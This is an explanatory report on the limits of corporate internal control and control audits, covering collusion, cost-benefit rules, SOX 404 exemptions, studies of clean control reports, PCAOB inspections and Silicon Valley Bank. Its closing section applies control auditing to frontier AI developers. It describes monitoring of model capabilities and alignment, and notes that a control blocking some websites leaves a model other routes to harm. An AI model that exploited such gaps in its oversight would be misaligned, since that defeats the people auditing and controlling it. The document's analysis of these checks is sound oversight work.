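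These two positions are compatible, because an examiner can still ask whether the auditor looked for evidence outside the suspected parties' control. At Wirecard, the missing cash was a large part of the company's reported assets, so a confirmation from the bank was much more useful than another letter from the trustee.

The PCAOB has since tightened its rules on confirmations for audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The current standard requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties, or to get reliable evidence by looking directly at records that a knowledgeable outsider keeps. Auditors must also control the confirmation process, so that managers cannot choose where a request goes or intercept the reply.

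### Countermeasures and their limits

Rotating people between jobs can break up a partnership and give someone new a reason to look at the old records. A compulsory two-week holiday has a similar effect for a shorter time, as long as the accomplice doesn't do the absent employee's work. In ACFE's study, the median loss was $300,000 when a perpetrator was unusually close to a vendor or customer and $250,000 when one refused to take holidays, compared with $104,000 for all cases. These figures are consistent with the case for rotation but don't prove it, since colleagues may only remember such habits after a large fraud comes to light. Rotation also replaces experienced buyers with people who know less about the goods, and a supplier who bribed the old buyer can approach the new one.

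Direct confirmation from a bank or customer lets an auditor bypass the company's records. When confirming a bank balance, it works best if the auditor finds the bank's contact details independently and writes to a central office rather than to a contact the company suggests. The Italian dairy group Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America disowned a letter that appeared to confirm almost €4 billion in a subsidiary's account. Better control of the request and the reply can defeat such a forgery. It offers less protection against a real customer who confirms a real debt but keeps quiet about a secret agreement to cancel it.

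Tips are useful because they can come from people the colluders never thought to include. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, almost three times as many as internal audit did. Just over half the tips came from employees, and almost a third from customers and vendors.

Organisations with a formal way to report fraud had a median loss of $100,000 and a median duration of 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The formal reporting channel may not explain all of the difference, because these organisations may also have had better controls of other kinds. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, who might be one of the colluders.

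Even a well-informed tip can fail if the recipient doesn't believe it. Pav Gill, a lawyer at Wirecard in Singapore, helped expose the company's accounting by giving documents to the Financial Times, which published its first reports based on them in early 2019. Germany's financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting on a further fall in Wirecard's shares, and later filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard survived for more than a year after the first reports.

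Authorities can also reward people who expose collusion. Under American competition law, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess may avoid prosecution, so every member has reason to worry that another will confess first. Since 2010 the SEC has been able to pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. A 10% award from a $20 million penalty would be $2 million, twenty times as much as an accountant would get from a $100,000 share of the fraud.

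Most ordinary theft is far too small to qualify for a whistleblower reward. An employee might also delay a report in the hope of a bigger penalty. Governments have to limit payments to people who planned the fraud, because otherwise someone could profit by starting a fraud and then reporting it. The SEC therefore doesn't count penalties that result mainly from conduct the whistleblower directed, and it pays nothing to someone convicted of a crime related to the case. These limits make rewards more attractive to a reluctant assistant than to the leader of the scheme, who may know more.

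Some evidence suggests that money encourages employees to report fraud. In a 2010 study of alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare but only 14% elsewhere. Healthcare workers can often claim a share of what the government recovers from companies that overcharge it, which may explain the difference, although the industry differs from others in many ways. The reward covers only fraud against the government, so it offered nothing to a HealthSouth accountant who wanted to report that the company was deceiving its shareholders.

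## Cost as a limit on control

A company could make fraud harder by hiring more internal auditors, rotating its staff every year and confirming every balance with an outsider, but all of this costs money. The usual rule is that a control should not cost more than the loss it prevents. Companies that follow this rule choose to leave some risks uncontrolled. Cost therefore limits internal control differently from error or collusion, which defeat controls a company already has.

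### Where COSO puts cost

The 1992 edition of the COSO framework ended its chapter on the limitations of internal control with a discussion of costs and benefits. The 2013 edition took cost off the list of limitations and moved the subject to a chapter of "additional considerations", alongside documentation and the differences between large and small organisations.

Removing cost from the 1992 list of limitations makes sense because managers choose how much to spend on controls, while error and collusion remain possible at any level of spending. But listing cost reminded directors that some gaps in their controls were deliberate.

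The 2013 edition leaves managers to decide how to weigh costs against benefits, but it warns that "cost alone is not an acceptable reason to avoid implementing internal control". A small private company may decide that it can't afford a finance chief with experience of listed companies. It can't use cost to justify having no monitoring, because monitoring is one of the five components COSO requires.

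In COSO's 1992 examples, whether a control is worth its cost depends heavily on the business. An elaborate system for tracking raw material may not be worth buying if the material is cheap, keeps well and is easy to replace. A mail-order company needs detailed records of what its customers buy, but a builder of custom yachts probably doesn't. Controls can also drive away business, for instance when a bank puts creditworthy borrowers through too many checks.

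COSO notes that costs are generally easier to measure than benefits. A company knows a new accountant's salary but not which errors she will prevent, so a manager who relies only on firm numbers will tend to spend too little on controls.

The benefit of a control is even harder to measure when controls overlap. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an approval and then a bank reconciliation each stop nine in ten of the improper payments that reach them. Out of 1,000 improper payments, the reconciliation catches 90, but it would catch 900 if there were no approval. Because a control's benefit depends on the company's other controls, managers can't estimate each control's benefit separately and add up the results.

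### A $200,000 control

The rule can be written as a formula. A company should adopt a control if:

cost of the control < (probability of loss without it − probability with it) × size of the loss

Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of losing $5 million through a fraud. A control costing $200,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. The expected saving is 1.5% × $5 million, or $75,000 a year, so the company declines the control. Even a control that removed the risk completely would save only $100,000 a year.

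If the same fraud would also cost investors, lenders and customers $50 million, the total loss is $55 million and the control's expected saving is $825,000 a year, about four times its cost. The company's decision was correct counting only its own costs and losses, but it leaves the company and these other parties a combined $625,000 a year worse off in expectation.

The result also depends on the chance of fraud, which the company is unlikely to know. If the true chance is 6% and the control removes three-quarters of it, as before, the company itself would save $225,000 a year and should buy the control. The company can't learn the chance quickly from experience, because a company with a 2% yearly risk has an 82% chance of going ten years without a loss, and one with a 6% risk still has a 54% chance. Counting outsiders' losses makes the decision less sensitive to this uncertainty. With $55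 million at stake, the control would be just worth its price even if the chance of fraud were only 0.5%.

The formula treats a 1.5% chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $75,000. That is reasonable for a large company with many separate risks, because good and bad years tend to average out. It is a poor guide for a company that the loss would destroy, and a worse one for catastrophes from which nobody could recover. If losing $5 million would close a business worth $20 million to its owners, they should use $20 million in the formula, and the expected saving rises to $300,000. They may want to pay even more if all their savings are in the business. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such fraud is about 33% without the control and 10% with it.

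Bankruptcy also passes some of the loss to creditors. A company close to failure therefore has less reason to pay for controls that protect them.

### Would prudent officials count outsiders' losses?

Under the 1977 Act, controls must give the assurance that would satisfy prudent officials "in the conduct of their own affairs". This wording favours the narrow calculation, since people running their own affairs mainly count their own losses. On that reading, prudent officials would decline the $200,000 control. COSO's 1992 text similarly tells managers to consider the potential effect of a failure "on the entity".

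A wider reading is also plausible. Congress put the test in a securities law, and one purpose of such laws is to protect investors. Prudent people also take some care not to harm others. American negligence law has a version of the same formula, from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting injury, including injury to other people.

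Lawsuits can bring the two readings closer together. The $200,000 control pays for itself once the company's own expected loss from the fraud exceeds about $13.3 million. If the company thought it would have to compensate outsiders for more than a sixth of their $50 million loss, it would buy the control in its own interest. It might still decline if it expected to be insolvent by the time they sued.

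Outsiders' losses are also easy to overstate. When false accounts inflate a share price, investors who buy at that price lose money but those who sell to them gain, so counting only the buyers' losses would exaggerate the harm to investors as a whole. The remaining harm includes money that went to a bad business instead of a better one, and the higher return that wary investors demand from honest companies.

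Section 404 partly determines whose interests count in financial reporting, because whether a weakness is material depends on what would matter to an investor, regardless of what it would cost the company to fix.

### What control audits cost

A control audit can also be judged by comparing its costs with its benefits. The company pays for the audit, while investors receive much of the benefit. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which proposes exempting many more companies from these audits, reviews two decades of research on their costs and benefits.

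Companies publish their total audit fees but not the part that pays for the control audit, so researchers have to estimate it. In 2019 the SEC estimated the total cost at $210,000 per company per year. The GAO later examined 98 companies that had lost their exemption and found that audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 in the year of the change, though probably only part of that rise was due to the control audit. Two academic studies from 2017 gave lower estimates, about $100,000 and $73,000.

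Besides fees, companies pay for their own staff's time and for outside consultants. An earlier survey by the SEC's staff found an average total of $759,000 in the first year, including some costs that would not recur. A 2023 study estimated about $800,000, based on survey answers from at most seven biotechnology companies.

Frank Watanabe, chief executive of the drug company Arcutis, told a House hearing in June 2025 that control audits had cost his company roughly $11 million since 2021, according to Rehmann's *Understanding Internal Control Audits and Their Impact on Smaller Public Companies*. He compared this with the price of a large mid-stage clinical trial. The figure works out to more than $2 million a year, far above the survey averages, though Watanabe was arguing for relief.

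The GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that compliance costs are higher for larger companies "but more burdensome for smaller ones". A flat cost of $210,000 would be 0.28% of the value of a $75 million company but 0.01% of the value of a $2 billion one. Larger companies pay higher fees, but not high enough to remove the difference.

### Who is exempt

The main exemptions depend on a company's public float, which is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Companies with a float below $75 million do not need a control audit. Since 2020 the SEC has also exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million if their float is below $700 million. A newly listed company may qualify as an "emerging growth company" and go without a control audit for up to five years, unless it grows too large. Managers of exempt companies must still assess the controls.

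In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require control audits only at companies that have had a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and have filed public reports for at least five years. The SEC estimates that this would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that now need a control audit, though some of these are banks that would still need one under separate deposit-insurance rules. Even a company that went public at a value of $50 billion would need no control audit for its first five years of public reporting.

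About 1,150 companies would remain fully covered. They make up 19% of the companies the SEC counted but 93.5% of the total public float. The SEC took comments until 20 July 2026 and has not yet adopted a final rule. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* lists the $2 billion threshold and the wider exemption from control audits among the main subjects of the comments.

### Evidence on the benefits

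The SEC's figures allow a rough comparison between companies that need control audits and companies that mostly don't:

| Public float | Control audit | Managers reporting ineffective controls, 2021–2024 | Companies restating accounts for a material error, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million or more | Required | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| $75 million to $700 million | Usually required | 15.7% | 4.8% |
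| Below $75 million, or otherwise exempt | Not required | 41.8% | 5.4% |

The restatement figures for the second and third groups exclude emerging growth companies, and the figures for recent years may rise as companies discover more errors.

Exempt companies report ineffective controls far more often, but they are also smaller and have fewer accountants, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the audit. The small difference in restatements between the last two groups is also inconclusive, because many exempt companies have little or no revenue and therefore less to misstate.

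Among companies that reported ineffective controls in 2024, 69% of exempt companies had reported them for four years in a row, compared with 11% of the largest companies. Some exempt companies may be unable to afford repairs, while others may have decided repairs would cost more than they were worth. The auditor's scrutiny may push larger companies to fix their controls, although they also have more money to spend on repairs.

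A 2011 study by the SEC's staff found that auditors' testing generally led companies to disclose deficiencies that managers had not disclosed. Managers' and auditors' assessments now almost always agree. The SEC found only two disagreements in all the years for which it had both. The auditor may still contribute to the assessment, because a manager who learns of a weakness from the auditor is unlikely to deny it in the annual report.

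Better controls may also make it cheaper to raise money. A 2009 study followed companies that had reported control deficiencies and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. Their cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand, fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the time of that opinion. For a company with $75 million of equity, this would be worth about $1.1 million a year, several times the cost of the audit. But the fall probably reflects both the repair of the controls and the auditor's confirmation of the repair, so a company whose controls had always been good should expect to gain less.

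Share prices around the early deadlines allow a more direct comparison of costs and benefits. The SEC repeatedly postponed control audits for small companies, and a 2007 study compared companies that received longer and shorter delays. Among the smallest, with a median market value of $22 million, those with the longer delay gained 1.3% in value relative to the others, or about $290,000 for the median company. Investors, whom the audits were supposed to protect, seemed to think the audits cost more than they were worth. The study found no significant difference among companies with a median value of $509 million.

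The best recent evidence for relief comes from the 2020 exemption from the control audit for companies with low revenue. A 2024 working paper found that many of them dropped the audit, but it detected no significant decline in the quality of their financial reporting or change in the weaknesses that managers disclosed. The result may not apply to the companies in the 2026 proposal, whose accounts are often more complicated. But it casts doubt on older studies that found large benefits from control audits, since ordinary audits now require more attention to controls than they did in the early 2000s.

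### The dispute over wider relief

Supporters of the proposal argue that cheaper reporting would persuade more companies to list their shares and stay listed. The number of domestic companies filing reports with the SEC fell from 9,208 in 2009 to 5,466 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*. The 1,596 newly exempt companies would each save $210,000 a year on control audits, or about $335 million in total. The SEC expects the whole package, which also cuts other disclosures, to save $1.9 billion a year.

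The link between regulation and the number of listed companies is uncertain. Some of the studies the SEC cites attribute the decline in listings to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but others point to mergers and the growth of private capital. One from 2024 found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline.

The SEC also argues that managers are best placed to judge whether a control audit suits their company. An exempt company may still buy one, but fewer than 6% did in 2024. If investors valued control audits highly, they should pay more for the shares of companies that had them, which would give managers a reason to buy one. By this reasoning, the low take-up suggests that the audits are usually not worth their price.

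That argument depends on managers wanting what shareholders want. A finance chief who is overriding controls has a strong personal reason to decline a control audit, and the shareholders may not know enough to insist on one. The SEC acknowledges that managers' incentives sometimes differ from shareholders', and that companies may ignore benefits to outsiders, such as greater confidence in the market as a whole. Low take-up therefore shows that most managers think the audit isn't worth buying for their company, but it is much weaker evidence about the benefit to everyone else.

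At the 2025 House hearing, three of the four witnesses mainly criticised the cost of control audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. The fourth, John Coates of Harvard Law School, defended the benefits of the Act. One of the critics, Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware, cautioned that strong controls do not guarantee accurate accounts. He is right, but a control audit can still be worth its price if it makes false accounts somewhat less likely.

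The law professor George Georgiev supports simpler categories but opposes the current proposal. In a comment letter, Georgiev (2026) argues that Congress intended relief for emerging growth companies as a temporary "on-ramp" to full regulation, whereas the SEC would make lighter rules the permanent default for about 81% of the companies it analysed. He also questions whether Congress gave the SEC authority for such a large change.

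In response to concerns about investor protection, the SEC says that the companies eligible for relief represent only about 6% of total public float, and that the newly exempt ones attract more attention from analysts and large investors than the smallest companies do. Their small share of the float limits the possible damage to the market as a whole, but not the possible loss to someone with savings in one of them. If a company with a float of $1.9 billion pays $500,000 a year for its control audit, the audit is worth the money if it saves shareholders just 0.03% of the value of their shares each year. Researchers have had little chance to test whether it does, because almost every established company of that size has needed a control audit since 2004.

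## How well clean control reports have predicted trouble

In a clean control report, the auditor concludes that a company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. Researchers have tested how well these reports predict trouble by checking the earlier reports of companies that later restated their accounts or turned out to have committed fraud.

### The date and the limitations paragraph

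The auditor's opinion on controls applies to a single day, the last of the company's financial year. Suppose a listed furniture chain neglects its bank reconciliations from January to September, then hires an accountant who does them every month. If the auditor tests the new reconciliations and finds they work, the company can report effective controls at 31 December, and the control report need not mention the nine months of neglect. Investors typically read the opinion about two months after that date and don't get another for a year.

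The PCAOB also requires the auditor to state, in a standard paragraph, that internal control "may not prevent or detect misstatements" because of its inherent limitations. The auditor also warns that the conclusion may not hold in the future, because conditions may change or staff may stop following the procedures. The wording is much the same for every company, so it can't help a reader distinguish strong controls from controls that barely passed.

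### Warnings before restatements

When a company restates its accounts, researchers can check the control report issued with the original figures. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied restating companies whose errors they could trace to control weaknesses that existed at the time. Only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. The rest had reported effective controls, and their auditors had agreed. This proportion fell over time, so a general decline in reported weaknesses may not mean that controls had improved.

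Larger companies, companies that needed outside capital, and companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit work were less likely to report their weaknesses. Rice and Weber think this reflects the incentives of managers and auditors, though weaknesses may also be harder to find in a large company. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compares 56 companies that disclosed weaknesses for 2004 only in amended reports with 344 that disclosed them in their original reports. Company size and the share of fees for non-audit work were again associated with late disclosure.

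In 2015 Rice and Weber published a larger study with Biyu Wu. According to the American Accounting Association, it covered 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, but 314 of the 525 acknowledged weaknesses when they restated. So 30% of the 448 companies known to have had weaknesses had reported them before restating. The other 211 companies may have had effective controls that missed an error, as the limitations paragraph says can happen, or weaknesses they never admitted.

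Both studies probably understate how well auditors find weaknesses. An auditor who finds a weakness should do more testing, and the company may then correct its figures before publishing them. That company doesn't restate, so it isn't in the sample. The PCAOB also treats a restatement as a sign of a material weakness, so a company that restates may conclude in hindsight that a control that had seemed adequate was materially weak.

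An older comparison suggests that clean control reports are more reliable when an auditor has also assessed the controls. Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) reports that, among companies claiming effective controls, restatement rates were 46% higher at those where only managers had assessed the controls than at those where an auditor had too. But the companies without an auditor's opinion were generally smaller, so the audit may account for only part of the difference.

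### Warnings before fraud

Senior executives can override good controls, so a reported weakness might not predict fraud. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015) tested this in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, using 14,093 audit opinions on controls for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. The auditor reported at least one material weakness in 1,488 of them (10.6%). The researchers then used settled shareholder lawsuits and federal enforcement actions to identify frauds that came to light over the next three years.

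Researchers matched 1,406 opinions that reported control weaknesses with clean opinions on companies of similar size, growth and financial health. Within three years, fraud came to light at 2.49% of the companies with reported weaknesses (about 35) and 0.92% of those with clean opinions (about 13). A reported weakness was therefore associated with a much higher risk of fraud, but more than 97% of the companies that reported one had no fraud revealed in that time.

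Most frauds did not follow a reported control weakness. In the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017), 36 of 127 frauds (28%) did.

Company-wide weaknesses, such as poorly trained accounting staff, predicted fraud, while weaknesses confined to one account or process did not. In 27 cases the auditor had reported a weakness while an undiscovered fraud was under way, but a reported weakness concerned the same area as the fraud in only five of them. The version Donelson and colleagues published in 2017 also attributes the link to company-wide weaknesses. One possible explanation is that executives can commit fraud through whichever account suits them, as long as the finance department is too weak to stop them.

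The link may also arise because a reported weakness attracts lawyers and regulators, who then find frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Donelson and colleagues removed cases in which the legal complaint mentioned the weakness, and the link remained. They also found that companies with reported weaknesses scored higher on a measure of fraud risk based only on the figures in their accounts. Neither test is conclusive, since an investigator might follow up a reported weakness without citing it.

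In a small sample from their 2010 study for COSO, Beasley and colleagues found that adverse control opinions only highlighted reporting problems that the companies had already announced. Donelson and colleagues avoided counting such opinions as warnings by including only frauds revealed at least a week after the control report. The median gap between the report and the revelation was 464 days.

These opinions date from the first years of control audits, when companies disclosed more weaknesses than they do now. *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk* (2017) reports that in 2015 Jeanette Franzel, a member of the PCAOB's board, asked academics to investigate whether auditors were finding and disclosing all control weaknesses.

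### What a clean report tells the reader

Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 100 have a material weakness. Auditors reveal 30 of the weaknesses and raise no false alarms. That leaves 970 companies with clean reports, and 70 of them, or 7.2%, still have a weakness. An investor who put the risk at 10% before reading a clean report should put it at 7.2% afterwards. In general, the share of clean reports that hide a weakness is:

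w × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − w × r)

Here w is the share of companies that have a weakness and r is the share of those weaknesses that auditors reveal.

Nobody has measured what share of companies have control weaknesses, because researchers can count only the weaknesses that companies disclose. But researchers can estimate that share by dividing the share of companies that disclose a weakness by an assumed disclosure rate. In Donelson and colleagues' sample, 10.6% of auditors' opinions disclosed a weakness. If auditors revealed only 32.4% of weaknesses, then about 33% of companies had one, and about a quarter of the clean reports were wrong.

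The table repeats the calculation for other detection rates. The last column uses the SEC's figure for companies with a public float of at least $700 million, 5.2% of which reported ineffective controls in 2021–2024.

| Share of weaknesses revealed | Clean reports hiding a weakness, if 10.6% of companies disclose one | Clean reports hiding a weakness, if 5.2% disclose one |
|---|---|---|
| 32.4% | 25% | 11% |
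| 50% | 12% | 5% |
| 80% | 3% | 1% |

The answer depends heavily on the detection rate, the least certain number in the calculation. The 32.4% rate comes from restating companies and is probably too low for companies in general, so the top row is closer to a bad case than a best estimate.

A hidden weakness doesn't mean that the published figures are wrong. Fraud came to light within three years of only 1.6% of the opinions that Donelson and colleagues studied. Someone who ignored the control reports and predicted "no fraud" every time would have been right more than 98% of the time. A long run of clean reports followed by years without a discovered fraud is therefore weak evidence that the reports were informative.

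### Misstatements that controls prevented

Studies that start from restatements and frauds miss the trouble that controls prevented. Suppose 100 companies would each publish a material misstatement without working controls. Controls prevent 85 of these misstatements, and the other 15 companies later restate, ten of them after clean control reports. A researcher who examines only those 15 will correctly find that two-thirds had clean reports before restating, but will miss the 85 misstatements that controls prevented.

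Some of the benefit of control audits may be hidden in the same way. A finance chief who expects the auditor in January may repair a weakness in October. Her company then gets a clean report and has no trouble afterward, so it looks the same in the data as a company that had nothing to repair. Comparing audited companies with exempt ones gives only a rough idea of how many misstatements the audits prevent.

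Undiscovered fraud, by contrast, makes clean reports look more reliable than they are, because a company that receives a clean report and successfully conceals a fraud is counted as having had no trouble. Donelson and colleagues note that managers who are committing fraud have a particular reason to fix visible weaknesses before the year-end, because disclosing a weakness would draw attention to the accounts.

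### Defects that inspectors find in control audits

The PCAOB's inspectors examine auditors' work directly, without waiting for a restatement. They call an audit deficient when they believe that the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, compare the rates for the six largest firms, the first four of which are known as the Big Four:

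| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Many of the deficiencies concerned controls. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes eight deficient audits out of 64. In four of them, KPMG had not sufficiently tested the controls it selected, and in four it had not identified and tested any control over a significant risk. The inspectors cited the standard for control audits 15 times, down from 30 in 2024 and 36 in 2023. In one of the three deficient audits in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), Deloitte had tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices its client used to record revenue in certain business units.

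A deficient audit can still end in a correct opinion. The inspectors see the auditor's files but not the company's books, so they often can't tell whether an undisclosed weakness exists. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to a restatement. This is stronger evidence that the accounts were right than that the controls were sound, because a control weakness doesn't always lead to an error.

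The rates also don't describe a typical audit, since the PCAOB mostly selects audits that it considers risky. In 2025, it chose 12 audits at random from each of KPMG and Deloitte and found none deficient. Even if one in ten of the two firms' audits were deficient, a random sample of 24 would have about an 8% chance of including no deficient audits.

Sources disagree about whether audits have improved as much as the rates suggest. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's combined rate down from 20% to between 14% and 17%. The rate instead fell to 8%, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

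The article suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, because the SEC has replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. It acknowledges that this is speculation, and the PCAOB's deliberations are confidential. By contrast, regulators around the world reported findings in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 34%, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). But regulators choose audits in different ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that American inspectors have become more lenient.

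### Silicon Valley Bank

KPMG signed a clean report on Silicon Valley Bank on 24 February 2023. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March, after depositors had tried to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. Much like the hypothetical bank with accurate accounts described earlier, it had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose.

In its report, KPMG concluded that the bank's financial statements were fairly presented and that its internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of 2022. Neither opinion covered whether it was wise to buy long-term bonds with deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. KPMG's lead partner on the audit told Senate investigators that it was not the firm's job to assess a client's "risky or even reckless business strategy", according to *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report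 by the Democratic staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

Auditors have a separate duty to consider whether there is substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for the next year. KPMG went through 64 warning signs for Silicon Valley Bank and initially decided that none applied, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025). The Senate staff counted at least six that KPMG knew about and should have acknowledged. KPMG later conceded that it should have recorded the steep fall in the bank's share price, but called the omission a documentation error.

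The Federal Reserve had also told KPMG in April 2022 about "foundational weaknesses" in the bank's internal audit department. KPMG decided these did not affect its audit, and told the regulator in January 2023 that it had not relied on the department's information for more than three years. A weak internal audit department is a defect in monitoring, but it does not by itself prove a material weakness in financial reporting, because its failings may have concerned other risks. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations took no position on whether KPMG had broken auditing standards.

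Silicon Valley Bank's bonds make it harder to separate strategy from accounting. Accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at roughly what it paid for them if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. The bank classified many of its bonds this way, so a $15 billion fall in their value did not reduce its reported profit or equity. KPMG told the Senate staff that the fall was temporary and did not affect cash flows. That is true if a bank can wait for its bonds to mature, but a bank that has to repay depositors may need to sell them earlier. If Silicon Valley Bank was not able to hold the bonds, its accounts were wrong, and its controls over classifying bonds may have been defective too.

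Investors are making a version of this argument in court. In June 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss their claims against KPMG. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, recalled the earlier ruling that the investors had sufficiently alleged that KPMG's audit reports contained materially false statements, including about the effectiveness of the bank's controls. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. KPMG disputed that the complaint covered the clean report it gave days before the collapse, according to CFO Dive. Bloomberg Law's *SVB Investors Warn KPMG of Expanded Claims Over Bank Collapse* (2026) reported that the investors have since sought to add another audit year. In August 2026 the judge let them add a claim of securities fraud.

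Silvergate, another bank that failed that month, had given its investors a clearer warning. The bank, which served cryptocurrency companies, announced on 1 March that its annual report would be late, partly because its auditor needed more time to evaluate its controls. It also warned of substantial doubt about its survival, according to Bloomberg Tax.

### The expectation gap

Many accountants see the criticism of KPMG as an example of the "expectation gap," the difference between what readers think an auditor has promised and what auditing standards require. Dan Goelzer, a former member of the PCAOB's board, told Bloomberg Government that readers can't take a clean opinion to mean that a company is stable. Kris Bennatti, who runs an investment research company, said that the bank had described its risks in its annual filing and that the Senate staff misunderstood what audit reports are for.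 KPMG's American chief, Paul Knopp, said that auditors "can't know with certainty" what will happen after they sign, according to City AM's *KPMG stands behind audit of Silicon Valley Bank*.

Critics reply that auditors often know more than they tell the public. The Senate staff argued that auditors can know about deep flaws long before investors do. James Cox, a law professor at Duke University, accused accountants of a "total lack of a spine" when they ought to warn that a company may fail. He suggested that auditors list the facts supporting their view of a company's survival and the weaknesses that might undermine it. Readers would learn more from this list than from standard wording, but at a bank it might start a run.

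The limitations paragraph protects auditors less than some critics think, because it describes what controls can't do and doesn't excuse a failure to test them. In the Silicon Valley Bank case, the judge rejected the auditor's defence that the disputed statements were "mere opinions", according to KTMC, a law firm for the investors. In February 2025, however, a magistrate judge recommended dismissing a claim that BDO had given a false clean opinion after "either no audit or a sham audit", King & Spalding reports.

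The paragraph may protect auditors more in practice than in law. To show that the auditor was to blame, and not an inherent limitation, an investor needs evidence from the auditor's files, which are normally private. According to KTMC's *SVB Investor's Securities Fraud Claims Against KPMG Given Green Light* (2026), the new fraud claim against KPMG relies on about 300 allegations drawn from such files, which the investors obtained only through the lawsuit.

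The expectation gap explains complaints about the bank's strategy better than it explains the evidence from restatements. An investor who relied on a control report to warn of bond losses expected too much of it. But control reports are meant to disclose material weaknesses in financial reporting, and about two-thirds of the companies that Rice and Weber studied reported effective controls despite having such a weakness.

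## Control audits of AI developers

Control auditing is spreading from company accounts to the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and now covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier developer usually publishes a safety framework, its own rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons. Until recently, developers did most of the checking themselves. In 2026, six technology companies promised the White House that they would bring in outsiders, and Illinois became the first state to require an annual audit by law.

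### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four "layers of controls and audits", a phrase quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

- Technical controls monitor each model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
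- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal and external checkers.

This arrangement resembles the internal controls at a listed company. The fourth layer addresses a weakness at WorldCom, where the internal auditors reported in most respects to the executive who was directing the fraud.

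The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

It also doesn't specify an auditing standard or a level of assurance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that signatories have no common auditor or single testing method. One signatory could hire a firm to test its controls for six months, another could ask a laboratory to test one model for a week, and both could claim to have kept their promise.

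The choice between an "auditor" and an "evaluator" matters because the two usually examine different things. An evaluator tests a model, for example by asking it to break into a computer network, whereas an auditor tests the company's controls, for example by checking whether staff ran the required tests before each of the last ten releases. A company with poor controls can still produce a model that passes an evaluation, just as a company that never reconciles its bank accounts can publish correct figures.

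An auditor who examines the controls may still answer only a narrow question. In a control audit of a listed company, the auditor must test both the design of a control and its operation. The Accord's test is whether controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a developer uses software to block its models from 50 websites during training. If the software blocks all 50 every time, the control operates as intended, even though a model could do harm through any other site.

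### What the signatories have done since

The administration set up a task force to continue the work, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, which will cover "model control and accountability" among other subjects.

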